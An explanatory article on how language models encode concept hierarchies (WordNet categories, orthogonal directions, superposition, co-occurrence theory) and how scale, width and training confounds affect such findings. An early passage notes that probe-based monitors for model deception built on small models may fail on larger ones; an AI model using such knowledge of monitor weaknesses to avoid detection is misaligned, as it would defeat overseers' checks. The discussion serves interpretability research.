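# How the structure of learned concept hierarchies changes with model scale

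## What a concept hierarchy is and how it can be found in a model

A concept hierarchy, or taxonomy, is a tree of concepts in which each child is a kind of its parent or a part of it. For example, a robin is a kind of bird, which is a kind of animal, and Osaka is part of Japan, which is part of Asia. Neural networks that learn from text or images come to represent many of these relations, although their developers seldom teach them a taxonomy directly. A language model learns only to predict the next piece of a text, but the numbers it uses to represent birds can end up closer to those for fish than to those for flowers.

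It is much less clear what happens to this structure as models grow. A larger model might contain a cleaner version of the same tree, a more detailed one, or groupings that no person would make. This matters for studying models' internals because researchers often develop their methods on small public models and hope to use them on large ones. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of such methods, explains that findings should carry over fairly easily if separately trained models settle on the same representations, but may hold for one family of models and fail for the next if the models share only broad patterns.

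*How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) notes that developers increasingly monitor models for toxicity, truthfulness or deception by computing a score from their internal numbers. Deception includes both outright lies and misleading omissions. A monitor built from examples of lying will probably catch omissions only if the model represents both as cases of a more general concept. If the way models organize these concepts changes with size, a monitor that worked on a small model may fail on a larger one.

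### A small tree

Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, illustrate the idea with seven concepts:

```
organism
├── plant
│   ├── flower
│   └── tree
└── animal
    ├── bird
    └── fish
```

"Plant" is the parent concept of "flower", which is one of its child concepts. Linguists call the more general term a hypernym and the more specific one a hyponym. The distance between any two concepts is the number of links between them, so "flower" is one link from "plant", two from "tree" and four from "bird".

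*The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2025) defines the parent–child relation through sets of words. The set $Y(w)$ contains all the words in a model's vocabulary that have the attribute $w$, and an attribute $z$ is subordinate to $w$ if $Y(z) \subseteq Y(w)$. Every word for a bird is also a word for an animal, so "bird" falls under "animal". "Lives in water" does not fall under "animal", because water lilies live in water but are not animals. The two sets overlap, but neither contains the other.

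For a bigger tree, researchers usually turn to WordNet, a hand-built database of English that George Miller and others began at Princeton in the 1980s. It groups words with the same meaning into about 120,000 sets called synsets, and links the noun synsets by "is a kind of" relations. WordNet is not quite a tree, since a synset can have several parents and a word with several senses, such as "tree" (a plant or a diagram), belongs in several places. Nava and Wyart handle this by keeping, for each concept, the parent that puts it deepest below the root, and by dropping ambiguous words. Other choices are possible, so the hierarchy used to score a model depends partly on how the researchers built it.

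### Concepts as vectors

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, or list of numbers. This vector is the token's representation, and the number of entries in it is the model's width. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers. Each layer computes an update from the vectors it receives and adds it to them. After the last layer, the model scores every token in its vocabulary as a possible next token by multiplying the final vector, entry by entry, with that token's fixed unembedding vector and summing the results.

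A model therefore has no single representation of "bird". It has an unembedding vector for the word and a different vector at each layer in each sentence where the word occurs. For a name that spans several tokens, such as "Babe Ruth", researchers commonly use the vector at the last token. For a parent concept such as "animal", they must also choose between the vector for the word itself and a direction that the words for animals have in common. Two studies can find different hierarchies in the same model just because they used different vectors.

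An invented example shows how a tree can sit in such vectors. Suppose a tiny model of width three represented four words like this:

| Word | Entry 1 | Entry 2 | Entry 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| flower | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| tree | 2 | −1 | 0 |
| bird | −2 | 0 | 1 |
| fish | −2 | 0 | −1 |

The usual measure of how alike two vectors are is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

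Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. Here flower and tree score 0.6, as do bird and fish, while any plant and any animal score −0.8. Clustering methods turn these scores into a hierarchy, for example by joining the most similar vectors into pairs and the pairs into larger groups. *Latent Taxonomies* (2026) uses clustering to test whether a model's vectors contain a whole taxonomy, including its branching structure.

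Principal components are another way to see the hierarchy. The first principal component of a set of vectors is the direction along which they vary most, the second is the direction of greatest variation perpendicular to the first, and so on. In the example, the first component is entry 1, which separates plants from animals. Entries 2 and 3, which carry the finer splits, tie for second.

In real models, the individual entries of a vector often have no particular meaning. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) explains why this is so for vectors such as word embeddings. Multiplying every vector by an invertible matrix $M$ and building $M^{-1}$ into the next weights would change the entries without changing the model's behavior. Researchers therefore look for directions in the whole space. Cosine similarity needs caution for the same reason, since stretching the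 space unevenly can change it, although rotating the space does not. Any measured similarity therefore depends partly on the coordinates used to compute it.

### Superposition

A space of width $d$ has room for only $d$ mutually perpendicular directions, but a language model has to represent far more concepts than that. In superposition, a model stores more concepts than a vector has entries by using directions that overlap slightly. Elhage and colleagues point out that the number of *almost* perpendicular directions grows exponentially with width, so the overlaps can stay small. They still cause interference, where the presence of one concept makes others look faintly present too. Interference is tolerable when concepts are sparse, meaning that few of them apply to any one input.

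The tiny model above can show a crude case. If its width is cut to two, the flower–tree split can share an entry with the bird–fish split, because nothing is both a plant and an animal. The vectors for flower, tree, bird and fish become (2, 1), (2, −1), (−2, 1) and (−2, −1). All four words remain distinct, but flower now has a similarity of −0.6 to bird and −1 to fish. Only the lack of room makes it look as if flowers had something in common with birds.

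One reason to expect a model's width to affect its hierarchy is that width can limit how many features have perpendicular directions. In the simplified setting of *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026), all the directions can be perpendicular as long as the number of features the model represents doesn't exceed its width. With more features, some directions must overlap, and the model may leave some features out. It is less certain how well this describes full-sized language models, where Barez and colleagues still class superposition as a hypothesis.

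### Decoding a concept and editing it

The standard tool for finding a concept is the linear probe. A researcher collects vectors for words that name animals and words that don't, then fits one weight per entry, plus a constant, so that the weighted sum separates the two groups. The probe is then tested on words held back from the fitting. In the table above, a weight of −1 on entry 1 and 0 on the others separates the groups perfectly. If the probe works, the concept has a linear representation, at least in the sense that a weighted sum can read it out.

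A probe with many entries and few training examples can fit almost any labelling, so careful researchers also train one on random labels and report how much better the real probe does. Even a sound probe shows only that the information is present. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, explains that a probe establishes a correlation between a representation and a property, but not whether the property plays any part in the model's predictions. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) gives an example of a small network in which a probe detects information that, by construction, has no effect on the network's output.

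To learn whether a model uses a concept, one has to interfere. If $w$ is the direction that a probe has found, a researcher can remove it from a vector $h$ by computing

$$\tilde{h} = h - \frac{h \cdot w}{\|w\|^2}\, w$$

and see whether the model's behaviour changes. A change suggests that the direction mattered. No change is harder to interpret, since the model may carry the same information elsewhere.

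The alternative is to swap one concept for another. Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, give a model the text "Paris is part of", subtract the direction for "part of France" from its vectors, and add the one for "part of Germany". The edit succeeds if Germany becomes the more likely continuation. They call the score for these edits Causality and report it separately from Accuracy, which measures whether the right parent can be decoded. A successful edit is better evidence than a probe, but the added direction may also disturb other concepts or produce the expected answer in an unintended way.

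### Four properties that can come apart

Claims that larger models have "better" concept hierarchies tend not to distinguish between several properties, and a model could improve in one while getting worse in another.

The most direct way to evaluate a model's hierarchy is to check whether concepts that are close in a reference taxonomy, such as WordNet or a biologist's classification, are also close in the model. The result depends on the reference as well as on the model. For example, a model that groups knives with saucepans may score lower even though it has correctly learned that both are used in kitchens.

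Linearity concerns the form of the encoding. Suppose a model gave all animals long vectors and all plants short ones, with both groups pointing in all directions. Vector length would then separate animals from plants without error, but no weighted sum of the vector's components could, so the model would encode the taxonomy nonlinearly. A model might also have a linear direction for a category that appears in no taxonomy.

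Similarity to human categories is different from similarity to WordNet. WordNet lists the penguin and the robin equally as birds, whereas people find the robin a better example (psychologists call this typicality). A model that moved closer to WordNet could therefore move away from human judgement.

Ease of interpretation is measured by how much work it takes a person to find a concept in the model, name it, and predict from the name what the model will do. This depends on the available tools, such as sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a representation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. It also depends on whether people have a word for the concept. Barez and colleagues define a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information and deliberately do not require that humans have a word for it. A very large model might contain a tidy, linear hierarchy whose branches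 match no English words.

### Three kinds of scale

"Scale" is also ambiguous. It can mean the number of parameters (the weights adjusted during training), the amount of training data, or the model's width. There are different reasons to expect each to matter: more parameters allow more elaborate computation, more data gives better evidence about rare concepts, and more width reduces the pressure towards superposition.

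Width, depth and parameter count are hard to separate in practice because they often increase together. The *Ministral 3* (2026) report describes a family of language models from the French company Mistral. The 3-billion-parameter model has a width of 3,072 and 26 layers, the 8-billion model has a width of 4,096 and 34 layers, and the 14-billion model has a width of 5,120 and 40 layers. A model can also have more than one parameter count. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes one model with 26 billion parameters, of which only 3.8 billion are active for any given token, and another with 2.3 billion "effective" parameters out of 5 billion in total.

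### Why released models make weak comparisons

The easiest way to study scale is to download models of several sizes and measure them all. These models come in families, each released by one developer and sharing much of its training method. Models from different families differ in nearly everything. *Saying, Not Knowing* (2026) lists training data, tuning recipe and provider as variables confounded with parameter count, and adds that comparing models within a family does not isolate parameter count either.

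Models of different sizes can also differ in their training data, which makes the effect of size hard to isolate. According to the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025), the model with 1 billion parameters was trained on 2 trillion tokens, the 4-billion model on 4 trillion, the 12-billion model on 12 trillion and the 27-billion model on 14 trillion. If the largest model had a finer taxonomy than the smallest, training on seven times as much text could fully explain the difference. The Gemma 4 models also differ in the kind of data they were trained on and in their design. Only the three smaller models were trained on audio, and only the 12-billion model lacks a separate component for processing images.

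Distillation, which trains a small model to match the output probabilities of a larger one, is a subtler problem. If small and large models in a family made this way have similar hierarchies, the small ones may have inherited theirs. Mistral made its 14-billion-parameter Ministral by pruning, or cutting parts out of, a 24-billion-parameter model and then training what remained to imitate the original. It made the 8-billion model from the 14-billion one in the same way, and then the 3-billion model from the 8-billion one. Meta's model card for Llama 3.2, which NVIDIA reproduces in its catalogue, also describes pruning and distillation for the 1- and 3-billion models, with the 8- and 70-billion Llama 3.1 models as teachers.

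Giving larger models more data probably exaggerates the apparent effect of parameters, while distillation probably hides some of it. There is no general way to tell how much these two problems offset each other.

Post-training, the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, can also vary with model size. Qwen Team's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) states that all sizes in that family were initially trained on the same 36 trillion tokens, which is unusually helpful for comparing them, but that the smaller models were then post-trained by distillation from the larger ones. It is safer to compare the "base" versions, from before post-training, where the developer has published them.

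The best public material comes from model families built for research. The Pythia models, from the non-profit group EleutherAI, were all trained on 300 billion tokens, and *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) uses them at sizes from 160 million to 12 billion parameters. *A Systematic Analysis of the Predictive Power of LM Surprisal* (2026) calls the scarcity of such families a major obstacle to research on scale, and gets around it with five Chinese models trained for the study, all on the same text.

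Pythia has limits as a test of scale. Width and depth still grow with parameter count, and because every model is trained on the same amount of data, small models get far more tokens per parameter than large ones (about 1,900 at 160 million parameters and 25 at 12 billion). The largest Pythia model also has only 12 billion parameters, whereas the open models that Google DeepMind lists for comparison with Gemma 4 include one with 1.6 trillion.

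## WordNet categories as orthogonal directions in Gemma and LLaMA-3

Park and colleagues, whose set-based definition of parent and child concepts appears above, also proposed a precise geometry for concept hierarchies. If a model encodes "animal" and "bird" as vectors, the vector from "animal" to "bird" should be perpendicular (orthogonal) to the vector for "animal". Pushing the model towards "animal" would then make animal words more likely without favouring birds over fish. They derived this geometry from assumptions about what it means to represent a concept, and tested it on the unembedding vectors of Google's Gemma 2B, with a width of 2,048, and Meta's LLaMA-3 8B, with a width of 4,096.

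### The causal inner product

Many choices of coordinates leave a model's behaviour unchanged, so a test for right angles has to start by choosing the coordinates. In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) proposed choosing them using concepts that can vary independently, which they call causally separable. For example, a text can switch from English to French whether it is about a man or a woman. They define a causal inner product as a way of multiplying vectors under which the directions for any two causally separable concepts are perpendicular.

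In practice, Park and colleagues estimate it by whitening. If $\gamma(y)$ is the unembedding vector of token $y$, the whitened vector is

$$g(y) = \mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1/2}\,(\gamma(y) - \mathbb{E}[\gamma])$$

Here $\mathbb{E}[\gamma]$ is the average of $\gamma$ over the vocabulary, and $\mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)$ is the covariance matrix, which records how the entries of $\gamma$ vary together. After whitening, the unembeddings vary equally in every direction. A matching change to the context vector, the final vector that the model multiplies with the unembeddings, keeps the next-token probabilities the same.

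*Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings* (2025) compared the positions of words along directions in models' embeddings with people's ratings of the same words, and found that the two agreed less after whitening. The paper's explanation is that human judgements draw on correlations between qualities, which whitening removes.

### Why a child should add a perpendicular component

Park and colleagues count a vector as representing "animal" if adding it to the context vector makes animal words more likely without affecting concepts that are causally separable from "animal" or subordinate to it. For example, adding the vector must not affect the choice between mammal and bird, which is subordinate to "animal".

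If "dog" had a larger inner product with the animal vector than "cat", adding the vector would make "dog" more likely relative to "cat". In the ideal case, then, every animal word has the same inner product with the animal vector and, given a suitable origin, every other word has an inner product of zero. The value shared by the animal words fixes the vector's length, which makes it meaningful to add and subtract concept vectors.

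The main theorem states that if $z$ is a child of $w$, their vectors satisfy

$$\bar\ell_w \perp (\bar\ell_z - \bar\ell_w)$$

The categories "bird" and "animal" illustrate why. The difference $\bar\ell_{bird} - \bar\ell_{animal}$ has a product of zero with every non-animal word, one constant product with all birds, and another with all other animals. Adding this difference therefore changes only the balance between birds and other animals. Adding the animal vector must not change that balance, so the difference and the animal vector are perpendicular under the causal inner product.

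The invented four-word model above has the same property. If the vector for "plant" is the average of flower and tree, (2, 0, 0), then flower minus plant is (0, 1, 0), and the dot product of this difference with the plant vector is zero.

The difference between sibling vectors, such as those for mammal and bird, is also perpendicular to their parent's vector, and successive steps down a branch are perpendicular to each other.

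Sibling categories should also form a simplex, which generalizes the triangle and the tetrahedron. If the vectors for mammal, bird and fish lay on one line, moving along it to make fish more likely would also change the relative probabilities of mammal and bird. A model that can adjust the three probabilities freely must therefore place the vectors at the corners of a triangle.

### The test on WordNet

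Park and colleagues collected every WordNet synset that covers at least 50 words in Gemma's vocabulary, counting the words of all its descendants. This gave 593 noun and 364 verb categories. For each one they fitted a vector with a variant of linear discriminant analysis, which looks for a direction along which the category's words lie close together but far from other words. The direction is proportional to $\mathrm{Cov}(g_w)^{\dagger}\,\mathbb{E}(g_w)$, which is the average vector of the category's words, discounted where those words disagree. ($\dagger$ marks a pseudo-inverse, a substitute for matrices that have no exact inverse.)

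The researchers first fitted each category's vector to 70% of its words and tested it on the other 30%. The theory predicts a score of 1 for members of the category and 0 for other words. The held-out members averaged close to 1, and random words averaged close to 0. When the researchers shuffled the unembeddings among the tokens, the held-out members also fell to about 0. This is good evidence that most WordNet categories have a direction that generalizes to new words.

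They then measured the cosine between each child-minus-parent difference and the parent. It was close to 0 for nouns and verbs in Gemma and for nouns in LLaMA-3, where they tested only nouns. It was not close to 0 in Gemma's original coordinates, without whitening.

A third test added the difference between the vectors for two parent categories to the context vector. Moving from "plant" to "animal" raised the log-odds of animal words against plant words by 5.13 on average, while the log-odds of reptile words against mammal words changed by only −0.06. The second figure had a standard deviation of 1.22, so many individual pairs of words did shift, but in opposite directions that cancelled out on average. The result is also weaker evidence than it sounds, because the change in log-odds is the product of the added vector with the difference between two unembeddings, and the researchers had fitted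 the vectors to the same words.

The pattern appears in both Gemma and LLaMA-3, so it is not peculiar to one developer's model, but two models from different families cannot show a trend with size. Park and colleagues call the findings "largely analogous" and present them as plots, without a summary score for comparing the models. The tests also differed, since the LLaMA-3 plots cover only about 400 noun categories.

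### The random-vector objection

Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues, in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, argue that the orthogonality and the simplices are "trivially true in high-dimensional spaces". They ran Park and colleagues' code on material where they thought the geometry should not appear:

- **Emotions.** They grouped emotion words under headings such as joy and sadness. They expected joy words to have negative values along the sadness direction, since the two are opposites, but the values centred on zero.
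- **Nonsense.** They made five categories of about a hundred unrelated words each. One began with toaster, penguin, jelly, cactus and submarine. These gave similar right angles and simplices.
- **Untrained vectors.** They replaced Gemma's unembeddings with random ones, and the animal categories still showed the same geometry.

Golechha and colleagues begin their explanation with a model whose width is at least as large as its vocabulary. Whitening could make all of its token vectors exactly perpendicular, and the theorem would then hold for any hierarchy. They illustrate this with a vocabulary of six letters, three of which they label "bleggs" and three "rubes". Gemma's vocabulary is 125 times its width, but random vectors in 2,048 dimensions are nearly perpendicular anyway, so Golechha and colleagues expect the theorem to hold approximately for made-up hierarchies.

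The objection to the simplices is hard to answer because three random points almost always form a triangle. A better question is whether a category's words cluster at its corner. Kiho Park, replying on the discussion forum LessWrong, said that the theory predicts this but that the words are somewhat dispersed in practice. One reader, commenting on an earlier version of the critique, *The geometry of feelings and nonsense in large language models*, reported repeating the test with random tokens from Gemma's vocabulary. The random sets also formed simplices, but they lay closer to the centre than the animals did.

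Park's reply on orthogonality was stronger. The emotion plot did not use a vector for joy. When he estimated one from the critics' word lists, its cosine with sadness was 0.22, and the cosine between sadness and the difference of the two was 0.68, which is far from orthogonal. In an email exchange that the critics summarize, he and his co-authors also argued that joy and sadness need not be opposites in this space, since some contexts make both more likely. The critics still worried about what this would mean for steering a model from one emotion to the other.

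Park agreed that the original experiments had lacked baselines, and his team added several. One replaced each parent with a randomly chosen category, which moved the cosines far from zero. This is expected, because if a child $v$ and a false parent $r$ are perpendicular and equally long, the cosine between $v - r$ and $r$ is $-1/\sqrt{2}$, or about −0.71. High dimension alone therefore makes unrelated concepts fail this test, since their vectors are nearly perpendicular.

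Shared words can make them pass. Suppose a parent category has $N$ words, which include all the words of its child, and that shuffling has left all the word vectors perpendicular with squared length $d$. If each category's vector is the average of its words,

$$\bar\ell_z \cdot \bar\ell_w = \frac{d}{N} = \|\bar\ell_w\|^2 \quad\Rightarrow\quad (\bar\ell_z - \bar\ell_w)\cdot\bar\ell_w = 0$$

A nonsense child category is orthogonal to its nonsense parent merely because the parent's word list contains the child's. Park and colleagues found this with shuffled unembeddings and derived it in an appendix.

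To remove the effect, they drew a separate 70% sample of words for each category, so that a child's sample was no longer a subset of its parent's. The cosines stayed near 0 for the real unembeddings but moved to around −0.2 for the shuffled ones. The averaging argument predicts a similar shift, about −0.24 if the parent has twice as many words as the child and −0.14 if it has five times as many.

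This control answers the strongest version of the objection, since WordNet's categories pass it while nonsense categories fail. The longer critique relies mainly on the animal plots and a map of cosines, and does not address the control. However, the control does not show that the model has any special mechanism for hierarchies, because Nava and Wyart reproduced the near-orthogonality in vectors built from a simple model of how often words occur together (see the statistical theory in the next section).

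### How width affects the test

The random-vector argument matters even more for comparisons between models of different sizes. The cosine between two random vectors of width $d$ has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{d}$. Suppose researchers counted two directions as orthogonal whenever their cosine was between −0.02 and 0.02. Directions with no meaning at all would pass at these rates:

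| Width | Standard deviation of a random cosine | Random pairs that pass |
|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 0.022 | 63% |
| 4,096 | 0.016 | 80% |
| 16,384 | 0.008 | 99% |

The last row is the width of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. On a plot of these pass rates, larger models would appear to separate their concepts more cleanly, even if none of them had learned anything. Multiplying each cosine by $\sqrt{d}$ before comparing models removes this effect for random directions. By that measure, the cosine of 0.22 between joy and sadness in Gemma is about ten standard deviations from chance.

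Random vectors pass tests that compare a parent with the difference between two siblings. The child-minus-parent test is less vulnerable to this problem when each category has its own sample of words. In the averaging argument, the width $d$ cancels out, so the cosine expected from shuffled vectors depends on category sizes, not on width. Greater width only reduces the scatter around that value. A fair comparison across model sizes would use the same categories in every model and report how far the real cosines lie from the shuffled ones. Park and colleagues plot both but do not give the gap as a number.

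Departures from orthogonality may be more informative than orthogonality itself. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) applied the causal inner product to 31 concept pairs, many of them contrasts between two languages, in the 4-billion-parameter Qwen-3 model. The directions for most concept pairs with no language in common were close to perpendicular to each other, and the exceptions tended to follow known relationships between languages, a pattern that chance would not produce at any model width.

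### Adding images to a text model

In *Vision-and-Language Training Helps Deploy Taxonomic Knowledge but Does Not Fundamentally Alter It*, Qin, Varghese and colleagues (2025) measured how closely the similarities between concepts in a model match WordNet. They took seven text models and, for each, a version that its developers had trained further on images and text. They used Park and colleagues' method to compute the similarity of every pair of concepts in each model, then correlated the rankings with closeness in WordNet.

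The text models scored between 0.39 and 0.43, and their image-trained counterparts between 0.38 and 0.43. Scores within a pair never differed by more than 0.01. The two models in each pair correlated with each other at 0.95 to 0.99. Part of this agreement may arise because some developers freeze the text model's weights while adding vision.

Most of the image-trained models were still better at text-only questions that required taxonomic knowledge, such as whether a described scene containing a dog contains any mammals. In most pairs, the two models did about equally well when asked directly, for example, whether a cat is an animal. Qin and colleagues conclude that image training helps models use a taxonomy they already have. If so, a model can get better at applying the hierarchy while the geometry of its unembeddings barely changes, which makes that geometry a poor measure of the ability.

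The study doesn't really compare model sizes, since all seven text models have about 7 or 8 billion parameters, but it does show roughly how much scores vary at a fixed size. Vicuna, the oldest model, scored highest at 0.43, and the much newer Qwen2.5 scored 0.39. The standard deviation across random subsets of concepts was about 0.04, so a difference this small should not count as a trend.

### Categories as intersections of half-spaces

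Xiong (2026), in *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models*, defines a concept by its attributes instead of by a list of its members. Each attribute $m$, such as "can fly", has a direction $d_m$ and a threshold $\tau_m$, and an object with vector $v$ has the attribute if $v \cdot d_m \ge \tau_m$. The vectors that meet this condition form a half-space, everything on one side of a flat boundary. A concept is the region where several half-spaces overlap. For example, the eagle lies in the overlap of "can fly" and "hunts".

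Hierarchy then follows from the attributes. Each added attribute can only shrink the region, so a child concept with all its parent's attributes and some of its own lies inside its parent's region. This structure is a lattice, which, unlike a tree, lets a concept have several parents. For example, a bird of prey is both a bird and a predator.

Xiong tested the idea on objects from five branches of WordNet. GPT-4o listed the objects' attributes and assigned them, and Xiong fitted a direction for each attribute to the models' last-layer vectors. In LLaMA-3.1 8B, these directions recovered the attributes of animals with an F1 score of 82.5 and those of events with 71.5, while random directions scored between 45 and 50. (F1 combines the share of positive answers that are right with the share of true cases found.) Xiong then predicted which concepts fall under which by checking whether one concept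 scored highly on the attributes prominent in the other. This gave an F1 of 77.1 for animals and 68.3 for events.

The method was less convincing at combining concepts. Its top candidates for the overlap of "horse" and "zebra" included pony, stallion and foal, none of which is a zebra.

Xiong compares LLaMA-3 models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters. Scores rose a little with size for animals, plants and food, and much more for events and cognition. Xiong interprets this to mean that even small models capture concrete attributes such as habitat and movement, while larger ones use more of their capacity for abstract concepts.

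That is plausible, but the abstract branches also started lower and had more room to improve. The 3-billion model was distilled from larger ones, which may also have narrowed the gap. Width also grows from 3,072 to 8,192 across the three models, and the set of events has only 1,009 objects, fewer than the entries in even the narrowest vectors. Xiong reports no control with shuffled attribute labels at each size, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement reflects better abstract concepts and how much comes from giving the fitting method more dimensions.

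## How word statistics produce a hierarchy, from broad branches to fine ones

Words for related things tend to appear near each other in text. "Tree", for example, occurs near "plant" more often than near "organism". Nava and Wyart argue that this tendency is enough to produce the tree-like geometry of language models' unembeddings, without any mechanism dedicated to hierarchies. Their theory also predicts that a model with little capacity will represent only the broad divisions of a taxonomy, and that more capacity will add finer ones.

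### The co-occurrence matrix

Let $P_{ij}$ be the probability that words $i$ and $j$ occur close together, and $P_i$ the overall frequency of word $i$. Nava and Wyart work with a table of all pairs of words, whose entries are

$$M_{ij} = \frac{P_{ij} - P_iP_j}{\tfrac{1}{2}(P_{ij} + P_iP_j)}$$

The entry is 0 if the two words appear together as often as expected by chance, and 1 if they do so three times as often. It always lies between −2 and 2.

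This matrix matters because of word2vec, an older method that gives each word a single vector, learned from which words appear near which. As Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues explain in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026), the vectors that such a method learns depend on the eigenvectors of $M$. An eigenvector is a pattern of values over the words that multiplication by $M$ only rescales, so that $M\phi = \lambda\phi$, and the eigenvalue $\lambda$ measures how strong the pattern is. If $\phi_\mu$ is the pattern with the $\mu$-th largest eigenvalue, entry $\mu$ of the vector for word $i$ is

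$$W_{i\mu} = \sqrt{\lambda_\mu}\;\phi_\mu(i)$$

A word2vec model of width $d$ therefore keeps the $d$ strongest patterns and drops the rest.

Nava and Wyart then assume that $M_{ij}$ depends only on the number of links between the two words in WordNet, and that it is positive and shrinks with distance. They checked this on English Wikipedia, counting pairs of words up to 16 words apart and giving closer pairs more weight. For each distance from 0 to 6 links, they averaged $M_{ij}$ over 5,000 sampled pairs. The averages fell roughly exponentially, and the fitted curve was

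$$f(d) = 1.967\,e^{-1.235\,d}$$

Each extra link cuts the association $f$ to about 29% of its previous value. At one link $f$ is 0.57, which means the two words appear together 1.8 times as often as chance. At two links it is 0.17 (1.2 times chance), and at four links it is almost zero. The decline also held among pairs whose nearest common ancestor was at the same depth, so it is not just a result of close pairs tending to share a more specific ancestor. The decline is in averages, and individual pairs can deviate from it. "Dog" and "leash", for example, are far apart in WordNet but presumably appear together often. The theory treats such pairs as noise.

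### Why the patterns follow the branches

Nava and Wyart prove their results for complete binary trees, in which every node above the bottom level has two children. The seven-concept tree of organisms from the first section is an example. Swapping its plant and animal branches would leave all the distances and $M$ unchanged. Swapping flower with tree, or bird with fish, would also leave them unchanged.

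Because of this symmetry, the contrast between flower and tree is an eigenvector of $M$, whatever the exact shape of $f$. The contrast is the pattern that gives flower the value 1, tree −1 and every other word 0. Multiplying it by $M$ gives bird $f(4) - f(4) = 0$, plant $f(1) - f(1) = 0$ and organism $f(2) - f(2) = 0$. Every other word also gets 0, because it is equally far from flower and tree. Flower gets $f(0) - f(2)$ and tree gets the negative of that, so the result is a multiple of the original pattern.

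The first theorem generalizes this. The eigenvectors of $M$ can always be chosen so that each one either depends only on a word's depth in the tree or contrasts the two branches below a single node.

The second theorem concerns their order. The strongest pattern gives all the words the same sign. Among the contrasts, the strongest one at a node high in the tree is at least as strong as the strongest one at any node below it. The reason is easiest to see in the small tree. The contrast between flower and tree involves one level of words, so its strength is a single number:

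$$A^{(1)} = f(0) - f(2) = 1.80$$

The contrast between plants and animals involves two levels, so $M$ acts on it as a two-by-two matrix:

$$A^{(2)} = \begin{pmatrix} f(0)-f(2) & \sqrt{2}\,(f(1)-f(3)) \\ \sqrt{2}\,(f(1)-f(3)) & f(0)+f(2)-2f(4) \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1.80 & 0.74 \\ 0.74 & 2.11 \end{pmatrix}$$

The number for the finer split is the top left entry of the matrix for the broader split. In a taller tree, each split's matrix likewise contains the matrix for the next finer split in its top left corner. The largest eigenvalue of a symmetric matrix is at least as large as that of such a corner, so the broader split is at least as strong as the finer one. In this example, the broader split's largest eigenvalue is 2.71.

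On their own, the words "plant" and "animal" contrast exactly as strongly as "flower" and "tree", since both pairs are two links apart. The broad split is stronger because "flower" and "tree" are grouped with "plant", while "bird" and "fish" are grouped with "animal".

The proofs extend to trees with more than two branches per node, as long as all nodes at a given depth have the same number of children. WordNet is much less regular, so the theorems describe an ideal case. Noise also matters because it easily mixes patterns whose eigenvalues are close together, though it has little effect on patterns whose eigenvalues are well separated from the rest.

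### The seven-word tree at different widths

With the fitted curve, the seven eigenvalues for the organism tree are:

| Pattern | Eigenvalue |
|---|---|
| All words, with the same sign | 3.47 |
| Plants against animals | 2.71 |
| Flower against tree | 1.80 |
| Bird against fish | 1.80 |
| Three patterns that mostly compare levels of the tree | 1.73, 1.20, 1.06 |

An embedding of width two keeps the first two patterns. Multiplying each by the square root of its eigenvalue gives these vectors:

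| Word | Entry 1 | Entry 2 |
|---|---|---|
| organism | 0.90 | 0 |
| plant | 0.88 | 0.74 |
| animal | 0.88 | −0.74 |
| flower | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| tree | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| bird | 0.53 | −0.64 |
| fish | 0.53 | −0.64 |

At width two, the vectors separate plants from animals, but flower and tree have the same vector, and so do bird and fish. Width four adds two entries that separate the words in each pair, with values of 0.95 and −0.95. At width three, the two finer splits tie for the one added entry, and any mixture of them could fill it.

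The example also shows a problem with using cosine similarity to score a model against a taxonomy:

| Width | Flower and tree | Flower and bird |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | −0.18 |
| 4 | −0.13 | −0.08 |
| 7 | 0.08 | 0.01 |

At width four, the embedding contains every split in the hierarchy, yet *flower* is slightly closer to *bird* than to *tree*. The correct order returns once the embedding is wide enough to include the remaining patterns. A hierarchy of seven words exaggerates the effect, but the calculation shows that a score based on cosines could get worse as width increases, even while the model learns more distinctions.

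### Tests on Wikipedia and Gemma 2B

Nava and Wyart tested the prediction on 11,735 concepts, each with one unambiguous word. They built word2vec-style vectors from the top 2,048 eigenvectors of the Wikipedia matrix, to match the width of Gemma 2B, and compared them with Gemma's unembeddings after whitening. They then sampled up to 5,000 complete binary trees of 15 words for each of 21 root concepts, such as "organism" and "cognition".

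For each tree, they collected the $k$ strongest patterns in the actual vectors as the columns of a matrix $U_k$, and the $k$ strongest that the theory predicts as the columns of $V_k$. The agreement between the two is

$$g(k) = \frac{1}{k}\,\|U_k^\top V_k\|_F^2$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F^2$ is the sum of the squared entries. The score is 1 if the two sets of patterns span the same space, and averages $k/15$ for random ones. Comparing whole spaces avoids the problem of ties, which make individual eigenvectors arbitrary.

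Both the word2vec-style vectors and Gemma's unembeddings agreed with the theory much better than they did after the researchers shuffled vectors among words. They also agreed better than in a stricter control that shuffled only the 15 vectors within each tree. 144 root concepts had enough descendants to form seven-word trees, and most of these still agreed with the theory better than in the stricter control.

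The word2vec test mainly shows that the average trend also holds in individual trees, because the researchers calculated the vectors from the same matrix to which they had fitted the curve. The Gemma result is much stronger evidence, because Gemma learned its vectors by predicting tokens in a different and far larger body of text. However, the agreement was much weaker in the middle layers of Gemma 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, which the researchers tested by entering a single word such as "Animal". The theory assumes one fixed vector per word, and explains little about how a model represents a word in context.

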